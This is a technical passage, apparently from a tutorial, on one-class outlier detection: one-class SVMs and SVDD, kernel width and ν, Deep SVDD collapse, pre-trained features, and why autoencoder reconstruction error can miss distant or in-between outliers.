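and the detector flags $x$ when the score is above zero. Training points well inside the boundary have a weight of zero, so the builder needs to store only the others, called support vectors. Any support vector with a weight below the cap lies exactly on the boundary, which gives the value of $\rho$.

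### What ν controls

Suppose $\nu$ is 0.05 and there are 1,000 training points, so each weight is capped at 1/50, or 0.02. Every training point that the detector rejects has a weight of exactly 0.02, and the weights sum to 1, so the detector can reject at most 50 training points. At least 50 points must be support vectors, because the weights of 49 points could sum to at most 0.98. In general, $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points rejected and a lower bound on the share that are support vectors.

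Usually few training points lie on the boundary, so the detector rejects just under a fraction $\nu$ of the training data. The bound doesn't apply to new inliers, and the false positive rate on those can be much higher. Scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.svm.OneClassSVM* sets $\nu = 0.5$ by default. With that default and the built-in threshold, the detector will likely reject about half of the in-distribution data.

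When $\nu$ is 1, every weight must equal $1/n$. The weighted sum is then a kernel density estimate (KDE), which places an identical bump on each training point and averages them. Smaller values of $\nu$ concentrate the weight on fewer points, near the edge of the data. This saves memory, but it can also give a lot of weight to contamination. Suppose the training data are 98 inliers at 0 and two unnoticed outliers at 10, and the kernel is so narrow that the similarity between 0 and 10 is almost zero. If $a$ and $b$ are the total weights at 0 and 10, the dual problem minimises $a^2 + b^2$ subject to $a + b = 1$. Without the cap on each weight, the solution would be $a = b = 1/2$.

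| $\nu$ | Cap per point | Weighted sum at 0 | Weighted sum at 10 | Verdict on the outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | accepts |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | rejects |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 | rejects |

When $\nu$ equals the contamination rate of 2%, the two outliers look exactly as normal as the 98 inliers. It is therefore safer to set $\nu$ well above the suspected contamination rate and choose the threshold separately.

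### The smallest sphere around the data

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the data in a sphere instead of cutting them off with a plane. Their method, SVDD for short, looks for the centre $c$ and radius $R$ of the smallest sphere that contains most of the data:

$$\min_{R,c,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

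Its dual has the same constraints on the weights as before, and maximises

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x_i) - \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j)$$

With a Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x)$ is always 1, so the first term equals the sum of the weights, which is also 1. Only the second term then affects the solution, and the problem is the same as for the one-class SVM. The Gaussian kernel puts every input on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in the feature space. A plane cuts a cap from that surface, and a second sphere can cut the same cap. The two methods can differ with other kernels, such as a linear kernel on features of varying length.

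### Choosing a kernel width

The kernel width matters at least as much as $\nu$, and in-distribution data provide little guidance for choosing it. Tax and Duin (2001) explain that it is hard to decide how tightly a one-class boundary should fit because, unlike an ordinary classifier's boundary, it has examples on only one side.

Suppose that training points lie at 0 and 10 and have equal weights. The weighted sum at $x$ is

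$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-g x^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-g(x-10)^2}$$

and a higher value means more normal. The boundary passes through the training points, so the detector accepts any input whose value is at least as high as theirs.

| $g$ | Training points (0 and 10) | Midpoint (5) | Near a training point (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00000000001 | 0.18 |

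With $g = 0.01$, the two bumps merge into one. The detector accepts everything from 0 to 10 and scores 5, the midpoint of the empty gap, as the most normal value. With $g = 1$, it rejects the midpoint, but it also rejects everything else except the two training points, even 1, because the kernel is too narrow to generalise from them. The midpoint switches from accepted to rejected at a $g$ of about 0.024.

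A common rule sets $g$ to 1 divided by the number of features times their variance. Here that gives 1/25, or 0.04, which makes the kernel just narrow enough to reject the midpoint. Now suppose we centre this feature, so that the clusters lie at −5 and 5, and add 99 noise features with variance 1. The average variance is then 1.24, so the rule gives $g = 0.008$. The noise features have widened the kernel, so the midpoint again looks more normal than the clusters, although the gap between them hasn't changed.

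Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, used a $g$ ten times larger than this rule gives. In the example, $g$ would then be 0.08, and the detector would reject the midpoint. A factor of ten won't suit every problem, but a builder who has only tried the default should probably also try a narrower kernel.

### Many points and many features

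A one-class SVM needs no outliers and has few settings. Its training problem is convex, so repeated runs find the same solution. Its main practical drawback is the time and memory that training takes. Marques, Swersky and colleagues, in *On the Evaluation of Outlier Detection and One-Class Classification*, estimate that training time for SVDD grows with the cube of the number of training points, so twice the data takes eight times as long. Approximations can reduce this, and a linear kernel allows training in linear time. Memory is often the first obstacle, since the kernel values for all pairs of 50,000 points take up 20 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

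For a fixed $\nu$, the time needed to score an input grows with the size of the training set, because the number of support vectors must grow too. With a million training points and $\nu = 0.05$, every new input requires at least 50,000 kernel evaluations. Marques and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in listing scoring time as independent of training set size. The simplest remedy is to train on a random subset, though rare kinds of inlier may then be left out and later cause false alarms.

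High dimension causes a different problem, because irrelevant features add noise to every distance. Suppose inliers have $d$ independent features, each following N(0,1), and the score is the squared distance from the centre. Among inliers, this score has a mean of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. An outlier with a value of 10 in one feature and ordinary values in the rest scores about 99 higher. With 100 features, the standard deviation is 14, so the outlier scores about seven standard deviations above the inlier mean. With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is 141 and AUROC drops to about 0.69, although a value of 10 is just as abnormal. A representation with fewer irrelevant features would reduce this noise.

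### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed learning the representation and the sphere together. Their method, Deep SVDD, replaces the kernel's feature space with the output of a neural network $\phi(x; W)$, where $W$ stands for the weights in all its layers. Training pulls the outputs for in-distribution data towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i; W) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \|W^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

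The second term penalises large weights. The outlier score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre, $\|\phi(x; W) - c\|^2$. Ideally, the network can bring inliers together only by extracting features that they share and outliers lack.

Training a Deep SVDD network starts with training an autoencoder on the in-distribution data and copying its encoder weights into the network. The centre $c$ is the mean of the network's outputs from an initial pass over the training data, and it stays fixed while gradient descent changes the weights. The amount of computation in each training step depends on the batch rather than on the whole dataset, and the finished detector doesn't have to store any training points.

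A second version, the soft-boundary version, also learns a radius $R$ and penalises only the points outside it:

$$\min_{R,W}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \max\{0,\, \|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 - R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\|W^{\ell}\|_F^2$$

As in the kernel methods, $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of training points outside the sphere. Ruff and colleagues found that the simpler version performed slightly better, and suggested this may be because their training data contained no outliers.

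The objective has a trivial solution, which Ruff and colleagues call "hypersphere collapse". If the network maps every input to $c$, all the distances are zero and the detector can't distinguish outliers from inliers. For example, a network might multiply one number by a weight $w$, with $c = 1$, inliers at 1 and 3, and no penalty on large weights. The best weight is 0.4, which maps the inliers to 0.4 and 1.2 and gives them scores of 0.36 and 0.04. An outlier at 100 gets a score of 1,521. If the network also has a bias term, so that it computes $wx + b$, setting $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ brings the loss to zero, and the outlier gets the same score as the inliers.

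Ruff and colleagues prove that several design choices make collapse possible, and derive these rules:

- Keep the centre fixed. If training can move it, setting all weights and the centre to zero is a perfect solution.
- Choose a centre other than the output of the network with all its weights at zero.
- Leave out bias terms. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales outputs, usually includes a learned shift that acts as a bias, so the builder should turn that off too.
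- Use activation functions such as ReLU, which has no upper limit and a lower limit of zero. A sigmoid unit can saturate at 1 for every input, and the next layer can then use it as a bias.

These rules exclude many standard networks. In *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) instead prevent collapse by adding two penalties to the loss function. One injects random noise through a cross-entropy loss, and the other applies when the variance of the outputs within a training batch becomes too small. Neither the rules nor the penalties ensure that the network keeps the features that distinguish outliers. It can avoid total collapse and still lose most of the useful information, because discarding variation among inliers is an easy way to bring them together.

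The experimental results suggest that this happens. Ruff and colleagues trained on one class at a time and used the other nine as outliers. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 91.3% for a one-class SVM. On CIFAR-10, both averaged 64.8%. Ruff and colleagues chose the one-class SVM's kernel width with labelled test examples, which gave it an advantage. KDE reached 64.9% without that advantage. KDE did particularly well on frogs, deer and trucks, whose photographs share overall colours or layout, such as a street below and sky above.

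Deep SVDD did better than the one-class SVM at detecting stop-sign images altered to fool a classifier. Its AUROC was 80.3%, compared with 67.5% for the one-class SVM and 79.1% for an autoencoder. The test contained only 20 altered images, so the small lead over the autoencoder is weak evidence that Deep SVDD is better.

### Learning the representation first

Sohn and colleagues separate the two steps that Deep SVDD combines. They first train a network on in-distribution images using a task that needs no labels, then fit a one-class SVM or KDE to its features. This reached an AUROC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD. Part of the gap probably comes from their larger, more modern network.

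One training task is rotation prediction, in which the network predicts whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Another is contrastive learning, in which the network learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Contrastive learning pushes inliers apart, which is almost the opposite of what Deep SVDD does. Taken too far, it spreads inliers evenly over the whole feature space and leaves no empty region where outliers could be detected.

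Sohn and colleagues reduce this spreading in three ways. They use small batches of 32 images, take the features from a layer before the ones that compute the contrastive loss, and add rotated copies of the training images, treating each copy as a different image. The rotated copies take up part of the space, so the upright inliers can end up in a smaller region. The table gives AUROC in percent for a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel. The mean covers five image datasets, each weighted by its number of classes.

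| Source of the features | CIFAR-10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Network pre-trained on ImageNet | 80.0 | 84.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 90.8 | 87.1 |
| Contrastive learning | 89.0 | 86.9 |
| Contrastive learning with rotated copies | 92.5 | 89.9 |

The choice of features changes the result by more than 20 points, while replacing the one-class SVM with KDE in the last row lowers the mean by only 0.1 points. This small difference is expected because Sohn and colleagues kept the default $\nu$ of 0.5, so at least half of the training points were support vectors and the one-class SVM was already close to a density estimate. However, KDE on the rotation classifier's features reached a mean AUROC of 86.6%, compared with 83.1% for an earlier method that used the classifier's own probabilities as the score.

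Even a single Gaussian fitted to the features in the last row reached 92.0% on CIFAR-10. On photographs of faces, with glasses-wearers as the outliers, it reached 90.6%, compared with 84.5% for the one-class SVM. It also uses far fewer computing resources, since it stores a mean and a covariance matrix instead of thousands of support vectors. It is worth trying before anything more complicated.

Sohn and colleagues chose the learning rate, batch size and other training settings using 500 inliers and 500 labelled outliers from CIFAR-10. They reused these settings on the other datasets, so the CIFAR-10 figure is the most likely to overstate the method's performance. Rotation prediction assumes that inliers have a usual orientation. When Sohn and colleagues rotated the CIFAR-10 images at random, its AUROC fell to 60.7%, while contrastive learning with rotated copies stayed at 92.4%. Satellite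 images and cells under a microscope have no natural orientation either, so rotation prediction is a poor choice for them.

Sohn and colleagues also replaced between 0.5% and 10% of the training data with unlabelled outliers. Every detector got worse as contamination rose. The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel and KDE were better than simpler models on clean data but degraded more at high contamination, because they depend on the local neighbourhood of each training point. A small group of outliers can make these detectors accept the region around it, but it barely moves the mean of a single Gaussian.

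Sohn and colleagues also contaminated only the network's training data, and fitted the one-class SVM to a clean set of as few as 50 inliers. In this setup, contrastive features improved as contamination increased. The researchers think the network learned to distinguish inliers from outliers because it had examples of both. Features from rotation prediction still got worse. Someone with a million unchecked photographs can therefore train a contrastive network on all of them and check only 50 or 100 for the detector.

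### One-class models on pre-trained features

In 2020, training on the in-distribution data gave better features than a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Newer pre-trained networks have probably reversed this for ordinary photographs. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares six of them as detectors without changing their weights. DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, was by far the best with a nearest-neighbour score. It also beat NegPrompt, a recent method that involves fine-tuning on in-distribution data. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the in-distribution data, here ImageNet, made detection worse on three of the four outlier sets, probably because it keeps the features that separate the known classes and weakens others that would have revealed an outlier.

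Inspection of manufactured parts relies on the same kind of features, but for small patches of each image. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes the standard procedure. DINOv2 converts each patch of a few normal reference images into a feature vector, and all these vectors go into a memory bank $\mathcal{M}$. The score of a patch $p$ in a new image is its cosine distance from the nearest vector in the bank:

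$$s(p) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left(1 - \frac{\langle p, m\rangle}{\|p\|\,\|m\|}\right)$$

DINOv2's patches measure 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224-pixel square image has 256 of them, and ten reference images fill the bank with 2,560 vectors. The method needs no training, and the patch scores show where the defect is. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that the nearest-neighbour rule works when outliers are separated from the inliers by a known distance. However, if one reference image contains a scratch, the bank will contain that scratch too, and similar scratches will get low outlier scores.

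Results on MVTec, a set of photographs of intact and defective products, suggest how much pre-training helps. Sohn and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on about 240 images per product and reached an AUROC of 86.5%. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) reports more than 98% with nearly every pre-trained network tested. But Dinomaly2 also uses a different kind of detector, which learns to reconstruct the network's features, so pre-training can't account for the whole difference.

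The Dinomaly2 paper also offers a way to choose a network without using any outliers. Detection performance correlated strongly ($R^2 = 0.91$) with the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on the network's frozen features, which developers often publish. This rule probably holds only for networks used without fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on ImageNet normally raises accuracy there but made DINOv2 a worse detector in most of the tests described above.

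Even with good features, in-distribution data with several modes (separate clusters, such as cats, cars and houses) remain difficult. A single centre may lie in the empty space between the clusters, and an outlier there would get a lower score than any inlier. Nearest neighbours and a suitably narrow kernel avoid this. A mixture model, which fits a separate distribution to each cluster, also avoids it and takes less computation when there are many training points. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (2025) uses a mixture in which the data determine the number of clusters.

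### How the failures show

Developers can check for most of these failures with in-distribution data and a few artificial inputs. But they need actual outliers to detect whether the representation has lost the feature that distinguishes those outliers.

| Failure | How it shows | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel too wide | The average of two dissimilar inliers gets a lower outlier score than either of them | A larger $g$ |
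| Kernel too narrow | Nearly all training points are support vectors, and the detector flags far more than a share $\nu$ of held-out inliers | A smaller $g$ |
| $\nu$ too low for the contamination | A few training points have much larger weights than the rest | Inspecting those points by hand and raising $\nu$ |
| Collapse in Deep SVDD | The training loss is almost zero, and random noise scores the same as inliers | The design rules, or a penalty on low variance |
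| Several modes around one centre | False alarms come mostly from one kind of inlier | A mixture model or nearest neighbours |
| Too many irrelevant features | An inlier with one feature set to an absurd value still gets an ordinary score | A more compact representation |
| Too many training points | Training runs out of memory, or scoring is too slow | A random subset, a linear kernel or a single Gaussian |

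## Learning from in-distribution data with autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a narrow middle layer. Its encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ with $n$ features into a code of $d$ numbers, and its decoder $h$ turns the code back into a reconstruction with $n$ features. The middle layer, called the bottleneck, usually makes $d$ much smaller than $n$. Training minimises the average squared difference between $m$ in-distribution examples and their reconstructions:

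$$\min_{g,h}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \ell(x_i), \qquad \ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\|x - h(g(x))\|^2$$

The outlier score of a new input is its reconstruction error, $s(x) = \ell(x)$.

In *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, Michelucci (2022) reconstructs 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from short codes. Nearly all the reconstructions are readable with a code of 16 numbers, but with a code of 8, a 4 is reconstructed as a 9. A small code can store only the common differences between inliers, so it should lose whatever is peculiar to an outlier. Detection therefore assumes that an autoencoder will reconstruct poorly anything unlike its training data. The training loss does not enforce this, because it is computed without outliers.

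### A distant point with zero error

Suppose every inlier has the form $(t,t)$, where $t$ follows N(0,1), and the code is a single number. The autoencoder can rebuild every inlier exactly if the encoder averages the two coordinates and the decoder outputs that average twice.

| Input | Code | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 |
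| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The point (100, 100) is very far from the data, but no threshold can flag it without also flagging every inlier. The error measures only distance from the line, and the inliers occupy a short stretch of that line.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that the same thing happens with principal component analysis (PCA), building on work from the 1980s. PCA finds the $d$ directions along which the data vary most and projects each input onto the plane they span. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix $V$. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so $V^TV = I$. If the data are centred on zero and inputs are row vectors, the reconstruction of $x$ is $xVV^T$. Now take any row of $d$ numbers $c$ and let $a = cV^T$. Then

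$$aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

so $a$ has zero error. The length of $a$ equals the length of $c$, which can be anything. If all the training points lie within a distance $R$ of zero, a $c$ longer than $R + \delta$ puts $a$ more than $\delta$ away from every one of them.

A linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions, behaves identically to PCA once training reaches the optimum. Its encoder weights are then $VC$ and its decoder weights $C^{-1}V^T$, where the columns of $V$ are the leading principal directions and $C$ is some invertible matrix. Multiplying the two cancels $C$ and leaves $VV^T$. Bias terms only centre the data.

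### Non-linear autoencoders

Most autoencoders use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. This can give some distant points a large reconstruction error, but not others. If all the training points in the example have $t$ above −4, the encoder can compute $z = \max(0, (x_1+x_2)/2 + 4)$ and the decoder can output $(z-4, z-4)$. The point (−100, −100) is then reconstructed as (−4, −4), with an error of 9,216, but (100, 100) still has an error of zero. Bouman and Heskes think that in larger networks, few ReLU units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes linear there and has the same weakness.

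They tested this on two-dimensional data with a network whose layers have 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units. With ReLU units and a single Gaussian cluster, a region of almost perfect reconstruction extended well outside the data, and the error there was lower than in much of the cluster. Data along a curve gave a similar result, even with a much larger network. With two clusters, a low-error patch also appeared in the gap between them. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, confined the low-error region to the data when there was one cluster, but still left a low-error band between two clusters. Sigmoids are also hard to train in deep networks, so switching to them is rarely practical.

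For images, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points from across the code space and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the images. The reconstruction error was 0.014 for one image that resembled none of the three digits, but 8.47 for the best-rebuilt training image. An autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1 rebuilt a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images. Another low-error region contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which a detector ought to accept.

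These images show that blind spots exist, but not how often a natural outlier falls into one. Bouman and Heskes searched for blind spots deliberately, and an autoencoder's own outputs are the easiest images for it to rebuild. The blind spots also depended on the digits and the random seed, and sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, reproduced the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and measured an AUROC of 86.6% with the other digits as outliers. That may be acceptable for accidental outliers, but a fraudster who can try many inputs could continue until one falls into a blind spot.

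An autoencoder can also fail completely on ordinary outliers. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained one on eight features of simulated particle jets from top quarks and tested it on jets that contained hypothetical dark-matter particles. AUROC rose early in training, then fell to about 50% as the reconstruction of inliers improved, so the autoencoder with the lowest training loss detected these outliers no better than chance.

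### Why autoencoders rebuild outliers

One popular explanation is the "identity shortcut", in which the network learns to copy any input at all. *Statistical Non-linear Reconstruction Loss for Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls it a fundamental challenge. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough code rules it out. If the layers on either side of the code have $D$ units and the connections are linear, copying everything requires

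$$W_1W_2 = I_{D\times D}$$

where $W_1$ has $D \times d$ entries and $W_2$ has $d \times D$. This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknowns, and they conclude that there is no solution when $d < D/2$. In fact any $d < D$ is enough, since the product has rank at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$.

The reply is correct about the shortcut, but an autoencoder doesn't need to copy everything to miss an outlier. The network in the $(t,t)$ example cannot copy (1, 0) but still copies (100, 100). The CMS Collaboration tried codes of two to six numbers, and all failed. Cai and colleagues themselves observed that autoencoders with small codes rebuild some diseased tissue. They argue that the code should hold exactly as much information as healthy images contain, and they tested this by varying the code's size. The table gives AUROC in percent for two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and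 two of brain scans.

| Code size | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 60.5 | 48.6 | 86.5 | 80.5 |
| 32 | 62.8 | 52.5 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 56.4 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 61.3 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 72.8 |

A code of four numbers was best for the X-rays but lowered performance on Brain Tumor by 16 points. Cai and colleagues suggest that brain scans vary more among healthy people and so need a larger code. They found the best sizes by testing on labelled outliers, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

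A second explanation is interpolation between clusters. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and used the tenth as the outlier. AUROC averaged 67.7% but was only 13.1% when the outlier was the digit 1. The autoencoder may be able to assemble the missing digit from strokes of the others. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

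A third explanation is that different kinds of images share low-level features. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), which also learn a probability distribution over codes. A VAE trained on pictures of clothing reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothing. Its early-layer features correlated strongly with those of a model trained on digits, and its later-layer features correlated less strongly. Clothing and digits have similar edges, so an autoencoder that can reconstruct edges can reconstruct both.

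Simple inputs are easy to rebuild for the same reason. According to *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026), more complex inputs tend to get larger errors whether or not they resemble the training data. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on plain grey images. The AUROC was 0.6%, so nearly every grey image got a lower outlier score than nearly every photograph.

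These explanations mostly describe different outliers, so more than one can be right. The identity shortcut is probably the least important in practice, because many failures occur even with tiny codes. All of them are possible because training lowers the error on inliers but does not constrain it elsewhere.

### Measuring distance in the code

The simplest repair keeps the autoencoder and adds a second score. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, take the Mahalanobis distance $D_M$ between an input's code and the mean code of the training data, and add it to the reconstruction error:

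$$s(x) = \frac{D_M(g(x))}{\sigma_D} + \frac{\ell(x)}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are the standard deviations of the two scores on held-out inliers. In the $(t,t)$ example, the code of (100, 100) is 100 standard deviations from the mean, so the new term exposes it at once.

Denouden and colleagues trained on one digit at a time and used the other nine as outliers. At the code sizes they highlight, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. For the digit 8, adding the second term raised the AUROC from 77.8% to 83.6%. For the digit 5, it lowered the AUROC from 92.0% to 80.2% with a two-number code, though the combined score reached an AUROC of 94.4% with 32 numbers. The combined score also depended less on code size. When the digit 2 was the inlier and codes had 8 to 64 numbers, its AUROC stayed between 92.9% and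 93.8%, while the AUROC of reconstruction error alone ranged from 69.6% to 82.7%.

Like any score based on a single centre, this one is poor at detecting outliers between clusters, such as a blend of a 0 and a 1. A nearest-neighbour distance or a mixture model on the codes would suit clustered data better. Bouman and Heskes also warn that an outlier can have the same code as an inlier, and then only the reconstruction error can reveal it.

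### Rebuilding from stored patterns

A memory module prevents the decoder from receiving arbitrary codes. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, store $N$ learned vectors $m_1, \dots, m_N$ and replace each code $z$ with a weighted average of them:

$$\hat z = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, m_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, m_j))}$$

The autoencoder sets small weights to zero and rescales the rest, so that each reconstruction draws on only a few stored vectors. Training adjusts the vectors along with the network, and they come to represent typical inliers. A weighted average can't leave the range of the stored vectors. If the coordinates of those in the $(t,t)$ example lie between −4 and 4, the closest possible reconstruction of (100, 100) is (4, 4), with an error of 9,216. The autoencoder can still blend two vectors from different clusters.

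The module raised AUROC modestly, from 96.2% to 97.5% on MNIST, from 57.1% to 60.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 91.7% to 94.1% on video of a pedestrian walkway with outliers such as vehicles and bicycles. It added only 0.4 milliseconds per video frame. Yoon and colleagues object that it can also make inliers harder to rebuild. When Cai and colleagues tested it with a 16-number code, it beat a plain autoencoder of the same size on both sets of X-rays, but on BraTS2021 it scored 63.9% against the plain autoencoder's 82.6%. On the X-rays, choosing a better code size for the plain autoencoder helped more than adding the module, though Cai and colleagues used the test results to choose that size.

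### Raising the error away from the data

Yoon and colleagues attack the cause directly by turning reconstruction error into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\,e^{-\ell(x)/T}, \qquad \Omega = \int e^{-\ell(x)/T}\,dx$$

where $T$ is a constant. Their normalised autoencoder maximises the density of the training data. A density must integrate to 1, so a low error in one place has to be paid for with a higher error elsewhere. The autoencoder in the $(t,t)$ example breaks this rule, because its error is zero along an endless line and the integral is infinite.

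Computing $\Omega$ is infeasible for a realistic network, but training needs only its gradient. Each step lowers the error on training examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density. Most of those samples come from regions where the error is low, so training tends to find and remove blind spots.

In the test with one digit held out, average AUROC rose from 67.7% to 95.5%. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, AUROC rose from 17.5% to 92.0% on pictures of house numbers and from 0.6% to 96.3% on grey images. Most of the gain came from the sampling method. Yoon and colleagues start each search for samples from the decoder's outputs, where errors are usually low. An older method that starts from training examples averaged only 67.9% on the digits, because it rarely reached low-error regions far from those examples.

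The CMS Collaboration found this training unstable. Sometimes the errors on both training examples and samples grew without limit. A modified loss prevented that, but the autoencoder eventually began to rebuild outliers again, and this could not be seen in the loss. It could be seen in the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the samples would have to move to match the training data. The collaboration then used this distance as the loss, which made training stable. The lowest validation loss also coincided with the best detection, so the collaboration could decide when to stop training without using outliers. Training can take up to ten times as long as for a normalised autoencoder, but scoring a new input takes no more computation than with a plain one.

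### A response from 2026

In response to Bouman and Heskes, Yamaç and colleagues argue that an autoencoder can fail by reconstructing too much or too little. Suppose inliers lie on either the horizontal or the vertical axis. A linear autoencoder that can reconstruct both axes can also reconstruct the rest of the plane, including outliers such as (1, 1). A linear autoencoder with a one-dimensional code cannot reconstruct all the inliers. Only a non-linear autoencoder can reconstruct both axes but not the points off them, and ordinary training does not penalize it for reconstructing outliers.

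Their remedy, called "push and pull", adds a disturbance to an inlier $x$ to make $\tilde x$. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction of $\tilde x$ and $d$ is a distance, the added loss is

$$d(\hat x, x) + \max\{0,\; \alpha\, d(\tilde x, x) - d(\hat x, \tilde x)\}$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean inlier, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed one by an amount set by $\alpha$. A second autoencoder is trained in the same way on the codes of the first.

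On the digits 4, 5 and 7, enlarging the code from two numbers to nine raised AUROC from 86.6% to 89.3%. Push and pull alone added only 0.4 points. The full method, with the second autoencoder, masking and a penalty that favours sparse codes, reached 92.9%. The gain was larger when the inliers were sharp photographs and the outliers were degraded ones. AUROC on rainy images rose from 44.0% to 94.6%, even though the training disturbances included blur and noise but no rain. On CIFAR-10, however, the full method reached only 71.7%, well below the 92.5% that Sohn and colleagues obtained with a one-class SVM on contrastive features. Reconstructing pixels is probably the wrong approach for varied photographs.

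Yamaç and colleagues can guarantee a high error only near the disturbances used in training. A point like (100, 100) may therefore go undetected, so the builder has to check for such points separately.

### Checks before relying on an autoencoder

A builder can first train autoencoders with several code sizes, doubling from two, and several random seeds. The error on held-out inliers can't identify the best size. On the RSNA X-rays, this error kept falling until the code had about 512 numbers, although a code of four numbers gave the best detection of the sizes tested. A builder with some labelled outliers can compare AUROC instead. Without labelled outliers, even crude substitutes help. Yoon and colleagues chose their settings using grey images or digits before testing on other outliers. *J-PLUS* (2026), a search for unusual stars that cites Bouman and Heskes, tried codes of two to six numbers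 with penalties on large weights and chose five.

Next, the builder should test the detector on points far from the training data. For numerical features, take an inlier $x$ and the training mean $\bar x$, and score $\bar x + k(x - \bar x)$ for $k$ = 2, 10 and 100. In the running example, $k = 100$ turns (1, 1) into (100, 100). For images, it is better to move several standard deviations along each direction of the code, then decode the result and score the decoded image. The builder should also decode and score points halfway between the codes of two clusters. When the code is large, Bouman and Heskes suggest using gradient descent to search for distant codes with low errors. Someone should inspect any input that passes as an inlier, because it may be a rare but valid one like the slanted 1. If it is a real blind spot, using a distance in the code space may fix it. For numerical data, even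 a rule that flags any feature far outside its training range would catch (100, 100).

The last check is to compare the autoencoder with PCA, using as many components as the autoencoder has latent dimensions. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026), which looks for unusual objects in telescope data, ran both to see whether they found the same outliers. If the autoencoder is no better on the outliers available, PCA is the safer choice. It trains quickly and gives the same answer each time. It misses outliers that lie in the plane of its components, but a Mahalanobis distance within that plane can detect them.

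## Training a classifier on labelled outliers

A builder with labelled outliers can train a network to separate them from in-distribution data. The simplest such network is a fully connected classifier, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer before. It usually works on features from a pre-trained network. If $z$ is the feature vector of an input $x$, a classifier with one hidden layer computes

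$$h = \max(0,\, Wz + b), \qquad f(x) = v \cdot h + c, \qquad q(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

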